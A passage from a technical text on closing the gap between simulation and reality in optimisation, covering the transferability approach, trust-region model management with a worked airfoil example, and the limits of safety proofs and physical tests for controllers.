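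The transferability approach, introduced in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, relies more on measurement. Researchers test a few candidates on the real device and use the results to learn a function that estimates, from a short description of a candidate, how well the simulation will match reality. For a fish, the description might be the frequency and amplitude of its tail beat. The search then looks for candidates that both score well and are likely to transfer. This method can keep the search away from motions that the simulator handles badly, but it doesn't correct their scores, so it would also reject good strokes that the simulator scores too low.

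Trust-region model management does correct the scores. Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues (2000), in *First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization*, begin each round by running both models at the current design $x_c$. They then multiply the simple model's result $f_{\text{lo}}$ by a correction based on the detailed model's result $f_{\text{hi}}$. With one parameter, the corrected model is

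$$a(x)=\left[\beta(x_c)+\beta'(x_c)(x-x_c)\right]f_{\text{lo}}(x),\qquad \beta=\frac{f_{\text{hi}}}{f_{\text{lo}}}.$$

At $x_c$, the corrected model has the same value and slope as the detailed one. Suppose the detailed model gives a drag of 10 with a slope of −2, while the simple model gives 8 with a slope of +1, so drag falls in opposite directions in the two models. Then $\beta=1.25$ and $\beta'=-0.406$, and the corrected slope is $-0.406\times8+1.25\times1=-2$.

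The program searches the corrected model within a limited distance of $x_c$, called the trust region. It then runs the detailed model at the proposed design $x_c+s$ and compares the actual reduction in drag with the predicted one:

$$\rho=\frac{f_{\text{hi}}(x_c)-f_{\text{hi}}(x_c+s)}{f_{\text{hi}}(x_c)-a(x_c+s)}.$$

The trust-region method rejects the new design if the detailed model shows no reduction in the objective. It shrinks the trust region if $\rho$, the ratio of the actual reduction to the reduction predicted by the coarse model, is very small, and doubles the region if $\rho$ is close to or above 1.

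Alexandrov and colleagues tested this on a two-part airfoil at Mach 0.75, with RANS as the detailed model and frictionless flow as the simple one. They adjusted only the angle of attack and the height of the flap. The simple model's drag trend was opposite to that of RANS until the correction reversed it. The program reached the RANS optimum, with about 13% less drag, after 3 RANS flow calculations instead of 14, and in about 2.4 hours instead of 12.

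Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, prove that their version of the method converges to a stationary point or local optimum of the detailed problem. Errors in the simple model therefore can't permanently mislead the search, though errors in the detailed model still can. The version tested on the airfoil also needs gradients from the detailed model, so it would not suit a search that adds and removes limbs.

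The choice between these methods depends largely on how often researchers can use the reference. Minimal simulations don't require it during the search, the transferability approach requires a few tests against it, and trust-region management requires it in every round.

### What a safety proof or test establishes

Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller is safe in a model. For example, they might prove that a simulated underwater robot never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall. The proof can cover every starting position and command that the model allows, which no finite set of tests could do. But it is a proof about the model's equations. It applies to the real robot only if the real and simulated positions always satisfy

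$$|\mathbf{x}_{\text{real}}(t)-\mathbf{x}_{\text{model}}(t)|\le\delta<30\text{ cm}.$$

The error bound $\delta$ has to come from measurements or a separate analysis of the water, not from the proof. Measurements on ordinary controllers may give too small a value. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 equally good controllers and choose the one with the most clearance. If the model's errors in clearance are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the winner's simulated clearance will be about 16 centimetres too high on average, which is more than half of the 30-centimetre margin. The error could be larger still if the winner moves in an unfamiliar way.

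A model may also leave out a danger entirely. A helicopter that descends too steeply can sink into its own downwash and lose lift. If the simulated air never moves, this can't happen in the simulation, so neither a proof about the model nor a million simulated flights would reveal it.

A coarse model can support a guarantee if engineers know the direction of its error. For example, if the model never overestimates drag, a coasting robot will slow down at least as quickly in real, still water as it does in simulation, so a proof based on the model that it slows down in time remains valid. But a current from behind could push the robot forward, so the proof would also have to account for the strongest current the robot might meet.

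Tests on the real system avoid the model's errors, but their results apply only to similar conditions and to the controller that was tested. Even after 60 independent trials without a failure, a failure rate of almost 5% remains plausible. If engineers resume the search and find a new controller, they have to test that one too. If they use the old trials to choose it, they need fresh trials to judge its safety, because the search may have selected it partly for good luck in the old ones.
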